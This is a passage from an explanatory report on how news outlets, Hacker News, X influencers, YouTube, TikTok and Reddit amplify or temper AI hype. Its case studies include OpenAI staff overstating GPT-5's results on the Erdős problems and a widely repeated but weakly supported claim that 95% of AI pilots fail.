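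Magalhães and Smit call the assumption behind this coverage "open-ended technological inevitability". The journalists assumed that AI would greatly affect society, but not what the effect would be. Magalhães doesn't think this excuses them, and argues that by presenting AI as inevitable they served the interests of the largest technology companies and neglected people who want to resist it. A researcher who codes articles for superlatives would miss this way of raising expectations. The journalists may still have been right, as Magalhães concedes that the companies have the power to push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid.

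Lewis and colleagues summarise work by other contributors to the same journal, *Digital Journalism*, who found similar assumptions elsewhere. In Germany, even journalists who described local uses of AI in detail treated its arrival as settled. Chinese reporters amplified the excitement about ChatGPT although few people in China could use it, and those at commercial outlets relied heavily on technology companies and their executives. Bareis's reading of the *Times*, with its talk of an arms race, is consistent with these findings.

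Large counts of headlines give a calmer impression of AI coverage. In *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, researchers classified 20,581 headlines about AI from August 2024 to July 2025 and rated 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative. They call this 3.6-to-1 ratio an optimistic bias, but about 77% of the headlines were neither positive nor negative. A positive rating also doesn't always indicate hype. Stocks, investment and market forecasts were among the main themes, and sentiment software would probably rate an invented headline such as "Chipmaker's shares jump on AI demand" as positive, although it reports a past event and makes no prediction.

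The headline figures also aren't directly comparable with those of Vicsek and colleagues, who read whole articles. An editor may put a neutral headline on an enthusiastic article, or a frightening one on a sober article. Nielsen cites early work on British headlines about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. That work found that the headlines swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

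Two studies suggest that caution has remained common in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, covers the same three newspapers as Vicsek and colleagues, using 100 randomly chosen articles from each. Its eight frames include misuse and misinformation, ethical challenges, environmental impact, and whether AI is a boom or a bubble. The thesis identifies themes but does not code hype rhetoric as Vicsek and colleagues did, so it can't show whether such rhetoric became more common after ChatGPT. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers 12,924 articles from 12 news sources and compares North American news with news from other parts of the world. It records the moral of each story, meaning the lesson a reader might draw from it, and finds that North American news leaned towards cautionary tales.

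African coverage was more mixed in the sample studied by Nkoala and colleagues. Some writers expected AI to "revolutionise" farming and administration, others foresaw a "bloodbath" in jobs, and a third group explained what the tools could and couldn't do. The researchers judged that optimism often dwarfed the warnings, though they did not publish counts.

### Do journalists hype AI or temper it?

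Nielsen argued in 2024 that news coverage tends to be led by industry and often takes claims about AI at face value. His main evidence includes a review of 30 published studies, most of which found a strong increase in reporting on AI and largely positive evaluations of it. Vicsek and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the newspapers they studied were not fuelling hype and had a fairly cautious tone. Differences in outlet, period and definition explain much of the disagreement.

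Findings of cautious coverage come mostly from studies of elite newspapers, whose reporters have more time to call a critic than staff at websites that print press releases. Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other American outlets. The business press differs too, as do the technology sites that produced much of the coverage of products in Brazil. A general claim about "the media" averages over all of these, and the average depends on whether one counts outlets, articles or readers.

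The period a study covers matters because enthusiasm for AI rose and fell. The British study dates from the years of rising coverage before the 2019 peak. Vicsek and colleagues studied a dip, when writers had recent failures to discuss. Most of the studies in the review Nielsen cites also predate ChatGPT, so the review can't show how journalists have written about the much more capable systems released since.

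The main difficulty in studying AI hype is defining it. Nkoala and colleagues count both optimism and alarm as hype, and argue that even neutral explainers contribute to it by increasing interest in AI. By that standard, almost every article about AI would count as hype. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* instead lists ways that articles mislead readers about what AI can do. It reviews more than 50 articles from major publications and identifies 19 problems in a single *New York Times* article on AI in schools. Because the review was a search for faults, it doesn't show how common they are.

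Words like "revolutionary" are a poor test of AI hype on their own, because journalists also used them for earlier technologies. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) compares British news about generative AI with British news about big data, the collection and analysis of very large sets of records. The coverage presented both technologies as "Revolutionary" and "Important", but only generative AI as "Human-Like".

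In *AI hype in journalism*, the editorial of the *Digital Journalism* special issue, Dodds and colleagues (2026) want scholars to study how hype works rather than whether it is justified. They describe hype as exaggerated promises that move money and authority before the promised future arrives. In their view, journalists both create hype and scrutinize it, and reporting on Amazon's cashierless shops shows both roles. According to Shorey and Rodriguez, *The New York Times* suggested in 2020 that the pandemic had made the shops newly "viable". Investigative journalists later revealed that workers in India reviewed about 70% of the purchases on video.

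Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype does harm mainly by helping the AI industry gather power and resources, whether or not the claims hold up. This is reasonable to study, but it doesn't show whether a particular expectation was too high. That requires measuring the gap between what people expected and what the technology did. Counting positive and negative articles doesn't measure this gap, since a favourable article about a product that works may be accurate.

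The best-supported finding is that companies and their products supply much of the material for AI news. Studies from Britain, Brazil and parts of Africa all found this, and in elite American newspapers before ChatGPT, the people behind a product appeared in 167 of 208 articles. The evidence that journalists then exaggerate is weaker. In those American newspapers they usually did not, and most grand claims came from the people they quoted.

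### Why newsrooms amplify claims

Newsrooms rely on companies in good part because they lack time and money. Porto told Straight Arrow that news organisations under economic pressure struggle to pay for deeper reporting, and that the system rewards whatever is new. Hernandes and Corsi describe the same problem in Brazil, where layoffs have left fewer specialists, so general reporters have to cover complicated research. A company's announcement comes with an explanation, a picture and someone to interview. Dodds and colleagues point out that coverage of the metaverse, the virtual worlds that technology companies promoted in the early 2020s, was also rarely framed critically (about 11% of it), so the habit may have more to do with how newsrooms work than with AI.

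Some newsrooms also do business with the companies they cover. Lewis and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnerships with *The Wall Street Journal* and the news site Axios. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), which draws on interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, warns that the industry's dependence on technology companies for AI has received too little attention. For *Navigating the AI Hype* (2025), Kuai interviewed journalists in China about their reporting on AI. Lewis and colleagues report that some worried about their editorial independence and sought approval before writing critically about a company that might become a partner. These examples do not prove that deals make coverage more favourable. The *Journal* was already the most favourable of the three American newspapers in 2021–22, before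 the generative AI boom that led to such deals.

Journalists also have a stake in AI, since chatbots answer questions that people used to take to the news. *Chatbots as Artificial Intermediaries* (2025) suggests that reporters who fear losing their main function would naturally be drawn towards hype about AI. That fear could lead reporters to exaggerate what chatbots can do, but it could also lead them to dwell on chatbots' mistakes.

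Newsroom managers use the excitement about AI to get work done. For *AI Hype and its Function*, Schaetz and Schjøtt spent eight months observing an Associated Press programme that helped small local newsrooms try out AI. According to Dodds and colleagues, staff justified some existing automation projects by calling them "AI". This resembles AI washing, but the label was fair if a project used machine learning and exaggerated only if the software just filled templates with figures.

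In *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz*, Schaetz told Cho why a small newsroom needs some hype to start experimenting with AI. Even an experiment takes people away from other tasks and brings legal risks that a small newsroom would struggle to bear, so somebody has to describe what might be possible before anyone will commit the staff. Once the work began, the need to check everything undercut the promised time savings, and people had to step in at several stages of a supposedly automatic process. Managers reminded their teams that these were experiments with no guaranteed result, while developers kept suggesting that the problems would eventually be solved.

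These journalists had seen first-hand how much human work an "automated" system can need, and their experience should help colleagues who report on AI companies. Synth's *Littératie de la hype* (2026), a French adaptation and extension of a course by the German media-development organisation DW Akademie, teaches journalists to spot hype in press releases, front pages and interviews, and includes a module on criticism that feeds hype. Green doubts that this kind of literacy is the right remedy and prefers organised opposition, arguing that people who push AI do not depend on anyone misunderstanding it. Dodds and colleagues recommend a wider choice of expert sources, while Porto wants reporters to ask whether a product solves a problem and who benefits from it, which in the recycling plants would have meant interviewing a sorter.

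## How online technology communities spread claims

Readers of online technology communities help choose which stories get attention, much as newspaper editors do. They submit links, vote on them and argue about them in the comments, and software uses the votes to rank them. People who work for AI companies also post there, so a claim can reach a large audience before any reporter has looked at it. Reporters then write about what they see online, and readers post those articles in the same communities and argue about them again.

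### How a post gains reach

Hacker News, a forum for programmers and start-up founders, is the easiest community to study because its ranking rules are partly public. It belongs to Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, took the formula from published code and tested it by recording the top 60 stories every minute for several days:

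score = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalty

Points are the votes a story has received, and the penalty is 1 for an ordinary story and lower for one that the site's software or moderators want to push down. The story with the highest score goes to the top. Suppose one story has 30 points after one hour and another has 100 points after five hours, and neither has a penalty:

30 points after one hour: 29^0.8 ÷ 3^1.8 = 14.8 ÷ 7.2 = 2.05

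100 points after five hours: 99^0.8 ÷ 7^1.8 = 39.5 ÷ 33.2 = 1.19

The newer story ranks higher with less than a third of the points, and the older one would need about 196 points to match it. The exponent on age is more than twice the exponent on points, so a story drops quickly unless it keeps getting votes. A story with 30 points scores less than a quarter as much at five hours old as at one hour old.

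Early votes also bring in later ones, because a high position puts a story in front of more readers, some of whom vote for it. A few dozen people in the first hour can therefore decide whether many thousands see a claim. Anyone promoting a product has a reason to organise those first votes, and Hacker News warns in its FAQ that it penalises or bans people who ask for them. Quality News' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* proposes a different measure, based on minute-by-minute records of rank and votes.

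The ranking formula puts corrections at a disadvantage. A rebuttal posted as a new story the next day starts with no points and needs a new group of early voters. If it is posted as a comment instead, it reaches only readers who open the discussion and misses those who only saw the headline.

Penalties as well as votes affect a story's rank, and Shirriff found that about 20% of front-page stories carried a penalty. One kind, meant to catch quarrels, applied to any story with at least 40 comments and more comments than points. For example, an article fell from fifth place to 22nd when it reached 40 comments. This rule can push an exaggerated claim down the page because people are disputing it, but it also makes the dispute less visible. Shirriff's own article about penalties vanished from the front page after software wrongly detected organised voting and penalised it.

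These measurements are old, and the exact numbers may have changed. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives the same exponent of 1.8 for age in an earlier version of the code. The site's FAQ still describes the basic method as points divided by a power of time, and adds that users' flags, moderators and weights on particular accounts or sites also affect rank. Y Combinator's start-ups also get their launches placed on the front page, so some companies with a stake in the claims they make get reach that others have to win by votes. The site says its moderators interfere less than usual when a story concerns one of these start-ups.

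### How much of Hacker News is about AI

Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the business software firm Fractal, counted the AI stories among 24,910 that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and mid-August 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), he found 39 in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 174 in the quarter after that. The count had already reached 337 halfway through the third quarter of 2025.

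The rise is clear, but its size is uncertain because that last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest. The 24,910 stories cover 2,419 days, or about ten a day, so only about 470 would have reached the top ten between 1 July and 15 August 2025. If 337 of them were about AI, the share was 71%. One reader who kept a regular tally wrote in the Hacker News discussion of Perkel's post that AI stories normally made up four to six of the top ten. Perkel may have collected more stories per day in later years, counted loosely related stories as AI, or projected the figure to the end of the quarter.

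FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, a short summary of the study, states that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did the classifying and that the surge began with GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. A simpler count by beekthos (2026), in *Show HN*, suggests an earlier start. It measures the share of all new stories whose titles contain "AI" as a separate word. That share first passed 5% in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. It was 10.9% for 2025 and 14.4% for 2026 up to the time of the count, with a peak of 15.9% in February 2026. This method misses stories whose titles mention only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", but it doesn't rely on a model to judge what a story is about. Adding model and company names raises the 2026 figure to 21.9%.

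AI stories are more common at the top of Hacker News than on the site as a whole. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf (2026), a blogger who gets much of their traffic from Hacker News, looked at the top five stories on each day of February 2026. Only three days had no AI story among them, and many of the stories were announcements by companies selling AI.

Much of this attention was critical. Perkel's model rated 27% of top AI stories negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third, though 52% were positive over the whole period. Hacker News readers objected that Perkel had described one fair-minded essay as "pretty negative" when its author was mainly asking whether people wanted the future that AI companies were offering. Another reader suspected that the ratings were too positive, because ChatGPT tends to rate nuanced writing as optimistic. Nobody can tell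 which error was larger without a sample that people had also scored.

A negative tone may even help a story earn points. Dubach, in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, found that negative posts on all subjects averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for the whole sample. Dubach cautions that controversial subjects may attract both criticism and votes, so the tone itself may not earn the points. Dubach also estimates that about 65% of all posts on the site are negative, which makes the 42% for AI look low, but the two studies used different software and samples. The counts show a large rise in attention, which is only half of the definition of hype that Vicsek and colleagues use. They provide little evidence about whether the language grew more extravagant, and less about whether anyone believed it.

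### Influencers who share research papers

Two accounts on X (formerly Twitter), run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, have had unusual influence over which machine learning papers people notice. They post links to new research, often within a day of its release and before peer review. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for influencers who regularly shared new papers with a large audience without focusing on their own work, and found only these two.

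Weissburg and colleagues collected more than 8,000 papers that the pair had shared between December 2018 and October 2023. Where possible, they matched each paper with one that neither person had shared, using nine characteristics: the year, the conference or journal, free availability online, the number of authors, four measures of how well known the authors were, and the topic, as determined by software from the title and abstract.

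| Shared by | Matched pairs | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, similar papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

Weissburg and colleagues say the shared papers got two to three times as many citations as the matched ones, which rounds AK's ratio up. Because of the matching, it is unlikely that the shared papers got more citations merely because they were older, came from a more prestigious conference or had more famous authors.

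Weissburg and colleagues cannot rule out that AK and Komatsuzaki are good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. They list novelty, contribution and hype among the things they could not measure. Their nine covariates also leave out authors' employers, so a paper from a large company with a press office could have been matched with one from a small university. To check quality, they compared conference reviewers' scores for the papers in each pair and found no significant difference. However, only 939 of 7,222 pairs had scores, and a reviewer can give two sound papers the same score even if one is dull and the other exciting.

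They then used the review scores to adjust for some of these hidden differences. The reasoning is that better papers should get both better reviews and more citations, whereas a post on X should affect only the citations. So any advantage that shared papers have in reviews is an estimate of how much better they already were, and can be subtracted:

effect = (share highly cited − share highly rated, among shared papers) − (share highly cited − share highly rated, among similar papers)

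If 60% of shared papers and 41% of similar papers are highly cited, while 53% and 50% are highly rated, the adjusted effect is the 19-point difference in citations minus the 3-point difference in ratings, or 16 points. Before this adjustment, Weissburg and colleagues estimated that sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the top half for citations by 19 percentage points, and in the top tenth by nine. The adjusted effects were smaller but still above zero.

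The adjustment works only if the hidden differences affect reviews and citations equally. Hype probably affects them differently, since an exciting claim may attract many citations but only average reviews. Randomly choosing which papers to tweet would avoid this problem. Weissburg and colleagues mention two earlier randomised trials that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Machine learning researchers use X much more than most scientists do, so the effect may be real in their field, but its size is still uncertain.

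If the effect is real, two people's choices help decide what a field reads. They would be giving papers more reach, but the study does not show that they exaggerate the papers' claims.

### Health chatbots in the news and on social media

Reach and tone vary widely between channels. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024 described the use of language models in health. The researchers began with 62,783 English-language items that contained both a health word and an AI word, then used a language model to discard those on other subjects, leaving 21,773.

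| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Places AI in a wider social context | Explains how language models produce text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 6.2% | 1.1% |

Zhou and colleagues found that the tone was positive on average everywhere except in the news, where it was neutral, and that it grew more positive over the two years. It was most enthusiastic on YouTube and TikTok, where speakers used more words expressing certainty. One video described chatbots as "the doctors you can always trust". Journalists and universities wrote mostly about helping doctors with diagnosis and other clinical decisions, while about 27% of TikTok videos and 31% of Reddit posts dealt with therapy or other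 mental health support.

Warnings about health chatbots were common in the longer formats. About 79% of news articles and 76% of YouTube videos mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts. TikTok and Reddit users mentioned risks much less often, and TikTok had far more praise than caution. Only 3% of TikTok items and 6% of Reddit items mentioned that chatbots might damage relationships of care.

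Part of the difference comes from length, since a typical YouTube video in the sample had 14 times as many words as a typical TikTok video and so had more room for a warning. Zhou and colleagues left out the replies to Reddit posts, where other users would normally object or correct a mistake. The software that detected risks also made errors, scoring 0.74 against human judgement on a scale where 1 is perfect. A cheerful post may also be accurate, as it probably is when someone says that ChatGPT suggested a tasty recipe.

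The comparison weakens the idea that the press is the main source of AI hype, at least in health. In this sample, the news was the least positive channel and the most likely to discuss wider consequences. Content from ordinary users and video makers was more enthusiastic, and much of it had no editor.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions in number theory and related fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means that Bloom does not know of a solution, though one may exist in an old paper that few people have read.

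eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff turned the label "open" into a claim of discovery in October 2025. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" because it had found that one of the Erdős problems had been solved 20 years earlier. This was accurate, and Bubeck put the word "solved" in quotation marks. Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Finally Kevin Weil, the vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

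Each post made a slightly stronger claim than the one before. Sellke's "listed as open" accurately described Bloom's website, but Weil's "previously unsolved" was a false claim about the mathematics. The word "found" made the change easy to miss, because finding a solution can mean working it out or locating a paper that contains it. Bubeck also used the ambiguous wording in a post that about 100,000 people viewed, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry.

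Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", and that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the phrase as "a dramatic misinterpretation", which is a milder accusation. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The criticism came within hours, and OpenAI's staff deleted most of the original posts and admitted the mistake.

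Press coverage was therefore mostly about the correction, and some of it was too pessimistic. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But the blunder was in how people had described a literature search, so it was weak evidence about whether a model could solve such problems. The search had worked, finding papers that a specialist had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that AI was most useful in mathematics for work of this kind, and less useful for the hardest open problems.

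On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős Problem 333 on Bloom's site, believing it was the first that a language model had produced without help. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. Barreto apologised and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January 2026, the pair had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

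Larger results followed. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported new solutions to four problems and old, forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team's system solved nine of 353 open problems on its own, for a few hundred dollars each. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a finite set of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

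Weil's post was overhype because GPT-5 had not solved the ten problems he credited it with solving. Within three months, a newer model from the same company had solved an open problem, and within eight months another had settled one of the most famous. Readers who believed Weil expected too much of GPT-5, but the correction led others to conclude that language models could only look things up, and that underestimate lasted longer.

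Weil's claim could be corrected quickly because it concerned ten numbered problems on a public website, and the person who maintained the list was reading X. Commenters on the site later caught Barreto's error too. Such checking is now harder because people without mathematical training post AI-written proofs of 100 pages or more that, Bloom says, no human has read or will read.

### The report that 95% of AI pilots fail

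A pessimistic claim spread much further in August 2025, and its correction took much longer. It came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by four people connected with NANDA. NANDA is a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that designs ways for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work together online. According to the report's summary, reprinted in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, businesses had spent $30–40 billion on generative AI and "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

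On 18 August Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, a column for the business magazine Fortune, put the figure in the headline as the share of "generative AI pilots" that were failing. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to use a product widely. The report invited this reading. Its summary stated that only 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were bringing in millions, and it referred elsewhere to a 95% failure rate for business AI. Its own data did not support either statement. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later went back to those data, which covered AI tools built or bought for a particular task:

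| Stage | Share of all organisations | Share of those that ran a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into such a tool | 60% | — |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 100% |
| Put the tool into use successfully | 5% | 25% |

The 95% failure figure includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded, five times the headline rate. The standard for success was also demanding. A tool had to bring a "marked and sustained" gain in productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even or would pay off in its second year counted as a failure.

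Careful readers could have noticed a problem in Estrada's column. Estrada wrote that tools bought from specialist suppliers succeeded about 67% of the time, and that tools companies built themselves succeeded a third as often, or about 22%. Any mix of the two would succeed at least 22% of the time, but if 95% of pilots fail, only 5% succeed. The figures are consistent only if "success" meant different things in different parts of the report.

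The 95% figure also left out the most common use of AI, which was employees using personal tools for work. Fortune (2025) reported a day later that only 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions to a language model, but that employees at over 90% regularly used personal tools such as ChatGPT for work. According to the report, such tools mainly help individuals and do not show up in profits. Wiblin finds this odd, since a firm should have some chance of earning more when its staff get more done.

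The sample was small, and smaller than first reported. Estrada wrote of 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. The report was based on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders, and Fortune printed these numbers the next day. If the 5% came from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three companies. Three successes out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%, even if the companies had been a random sample. Wiblin's corrected rate is just as uncertain, since three successes among about ten pilots are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

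Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies linked to AI fell that week. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, doubted that the report was the real cause. Sam Altman had also said that he saw a bubble in AI start-ups, and Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. Earlier surveys with similar findings had not moved the market, including one from 2023 in which the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots failed to reach full use. According to Wiblin, Forbes, Axios, Harvard Business Review and dozens of other outlets repeated the 95% figure.

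Few of the people repeating the MIT report's claim about generative AI could have checked it, because the link to the report led to a form that asked for personal details and the reader's reasons for interest. A LinkedIn critic, whose post is reprinted in neonvagabond.xyz's *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, eventually found a copy attached to somebody else's post. Most readers had to rely on MIT's name, although the lead author worked at Microsoft and the critic could not tell how much MIT's faculty had been involved.

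The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. They blamed the failures on AI tools that could not learn or remember, and recommended agents, including NANDA's own project, as a remedy. By Wiblin's account, all four were developing or selling agent systems. Kahn pointed out the possible incentive within three days, but added that nothing indicated the project had skewed its results. Estrada's column quoted only the lead author about the findings. Among the newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, those with only invested sources usually leaned towards AI's benefits. Here an invested source supplied bad news, because it was offering a replacement for the AI that companies already had.

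The corrections began the same month. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quoted Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who wanted the project to publish its full data or retract the report. No one outside the project could look up the 52 companies, as Bloom had looked up ten numbered problems. When Wiblin recorded his account in 2026, the link still led to the form. In May of that year, Estrada's column still carried the original headline and the larger sample.

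## Whether technology communities are echo chambers

An outsider corrected Kevin Weil's claim about the Erdős problems within hours. Members of an echo chamber would seldom hear from such a person, or would ignore them. Researchers have a plausible explanation of how echo chambers form, and have found them in arguments about vaccines and abortion. There is less evidence about AI. Technology forums contain plenty of criticism of AI products, but studies of these forums reveal little about what members expect AI to do. An echo chamber would be a source of overhype if it inflated those expectations.

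### How an echo chamber could form

Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, simulated a social network to test whether two common habits are enough to create echo chambers: moving towards views close to one's own, and sometimes unfollowing people one disagrees with. Each simulated user starts with a random opinion between −1 and 1 and follows a few others at random. Users see the latest messages that the people they follow have written or shared, and each message carries its original writer's opinion.

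Users take notice only of messages whose opinion lies within a set distance of their own, called the tolerance. After reading, a user's opinion changes by this rule:

new opinion = old opinion + μ × average gap

The average gap is the mean of (message opinion − old opinion) over the messages within the tolerance. The influence strength, μ, is 0 for someone who never changes their opinion and 1 for someone who adopts the average opinion in those messages.

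Suppose that −1 stands for expecting AI to change nothing and 1 for expecting it to change everything. A user at 0.2 has a tolerance of 0.4 and an influence strength of 0.5, and sees four messages, at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.6. The sceptical message is 0.8 away, so the user ignores it. The others have gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

new opinion = 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

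The user then either passes on one of the agreeable messages or writes a new one. There is also a set chance that the user unfollows whoever supplied the message at −0.6 and follows someone else. Even if the user unfollows no one, the range of views they consider shifts from between −0.2 and 0.6, when their own view was at 0.2, to between −0.1 and 0.7, now that it is at 0.3. A mildly sceptical message at −0.15 therefore no longer has any effect.

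In simulations with 100 users and a tolerance of 0.4, the network split on average into two groups, each with nearly uniform opinions. A smaller tolerance produced more groups, and a large enough one produced a single group. When Sasahara and colleagues turned off unfollowing but kept influence, the links stayed as they were, and opinions sometimes divided into camps after a long time. When they turned off influence but kept unfollowing, nobody's opinion changed, but like-minded users slowly gathered together. When influence and unfollowing were both strong, separate camps formed about ten times as fast as when either was weak.

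Users ended up in much the same groups whether they picked replacements to follow at random or were recommended people with similar opinions, though the recommendations made the groups form more than twice as fast.

Users in the simulation only move towards the average of messages that others have already posted, so no opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme one at the start. Sasahara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include pressures towards stronger views. Their model can therefore explain why members of a group come to agree and stop hearing objections, but not why the group's expectations of AI would keep rising.

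The model also fits Twitter, where people follow individuals, better than it fits a forum. Reddit members see posts from anyone in the forum, ranked largely by votes, so someone who is tired of the sceptics there usually has to leave the whole forum.

Sasahara and colleagues compared the simulation with a network of 18,470 Twitter users who had retweeted posts about American politics in the six weeks before the 2010 midterm elections. They adjusted the influence strength and tolerance to fit these data and stopped the simulation once its camps were as separate as the real ones, so the match in separation was guaranteed. The simulated network also had about the right share of closed triangles (sets of three users who are all linked to one another), which is better evidence for the model. However, it lacked the few accounts with very large followings that real networks have, and other processes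 could produce the same two camps.

### How researchers measure echo chambers

To find an echo chamber among real people, researchers need to know both what people think and whom they hear from. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, studied more than a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a site popular with the American far right. They gave each user a leaning between −1 and 1. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, this was the average political score of the news organisations the user linked to. On Facebook, it was the average position of the pages whose posts the user liked. They then calculated the same figure for each user's contacts:

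leaning of contacts = sum of the contacts' leanings ÷ number of contacts

If a user scores 0.6 and their contacts score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the contacts' average matches the user's score exactly. If the contacts instead score 0.6, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, their average is 0 and the user hears a good deal of disagreement. An echo chamber appears in the data when most users' scores match their contacts' averages.

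Cinelli and colleagues define echo chambers as requiring opposing camps, so they conclude that Facebook and Twitter had clear ones but Reddit and Gab did not. Facebook users interested in vaccines formed two camps, each connected mostly to its own side, as did Twitter users who posted about abortion. Reddit users formed a single group that leaned left, and Gab users formed one that leaned right. If an echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear people who agree with them, Reddit and Gab could qualify too.

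This difference in definition matters for technology forums because a forum that attracted only AI enthusiasts would look like Reddit or Gab in this comparison, with one cluster and no opponents. To tell whether its views were unusual, researchers would have to compare its members with people elsewhere. They would also need a scale of opinion about AI, because the political leaning of news sites does not measure that.

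How closely a group's members are connected also doesn't determine how much they agree. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, choosing new people to follow from the writers of reposted messages produced about twice as many closed triangles as choosing at random, but a similar number and variety of opinions. Opinions could also divide into camps without any change in who followed whom. A few dozen opponents who answer one another every day would form a very dense network but not an echo chamber.

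### Praise and complaint on Reddit

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model classified the posts that mentioned only one AI system, rating 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. Three people also labelled 150 of these posts, and the model tended to rate posts they considered neutral as positive or negative. The positive and negative shares may therefore be somewhat too high.

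Discussion of each company takes place mostly in its own forum. About 86% of the posts about OpenAI's models came from r/ChatGPT, 86% of those about Anthropic's from r/ClaudeAI, and 91% of those about xAI's from r/grok. This is partly because Rahimzadeh and colleagues searched for forums about each company and did not include general ones such as r/technology, where people might compare several products or dismiss them all.

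To test whether people in the Claude forums were less critical of Anthropic's models, Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts about the models inside and outside those forums. Posts inside were more often negative, at 36.7% of 17,559 posts compared with 28.7% of 1,342 outside. Positive posts were about equally common, at 25.1% inside and 27.0% outside.

One likely reason is that customers use a product's forum to report faults. After Anthropic released Claude 4.1 in August 2025, the share of negative posts rose by 6.4 percentage points. Many users complained that its answers had got worse, while Anthropic had acknowledged a fault. People in other forums may mention Claude mainly to recommend it as an alternative.

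Opinion also changed over time. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from roughly 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025, with a sharp increase after GPT-5 replaced a model that many users liked. The share of negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. Users of these forums clearly responded to bad news about the products they discussed.

However, the comparison does not rule out echo chambers, because members could also reinforce one another's disappointment. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not track who read whose posts or whether individuals changed their minds. Some of the shifts probably came from newcomers. In the 25 days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, 2,253 posts discussed DeepSeek's models alone, compared with 119 in the 25 days before, and most of the people complaining afterwards had not been posting earlier.

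### Are technology forums more polarised?

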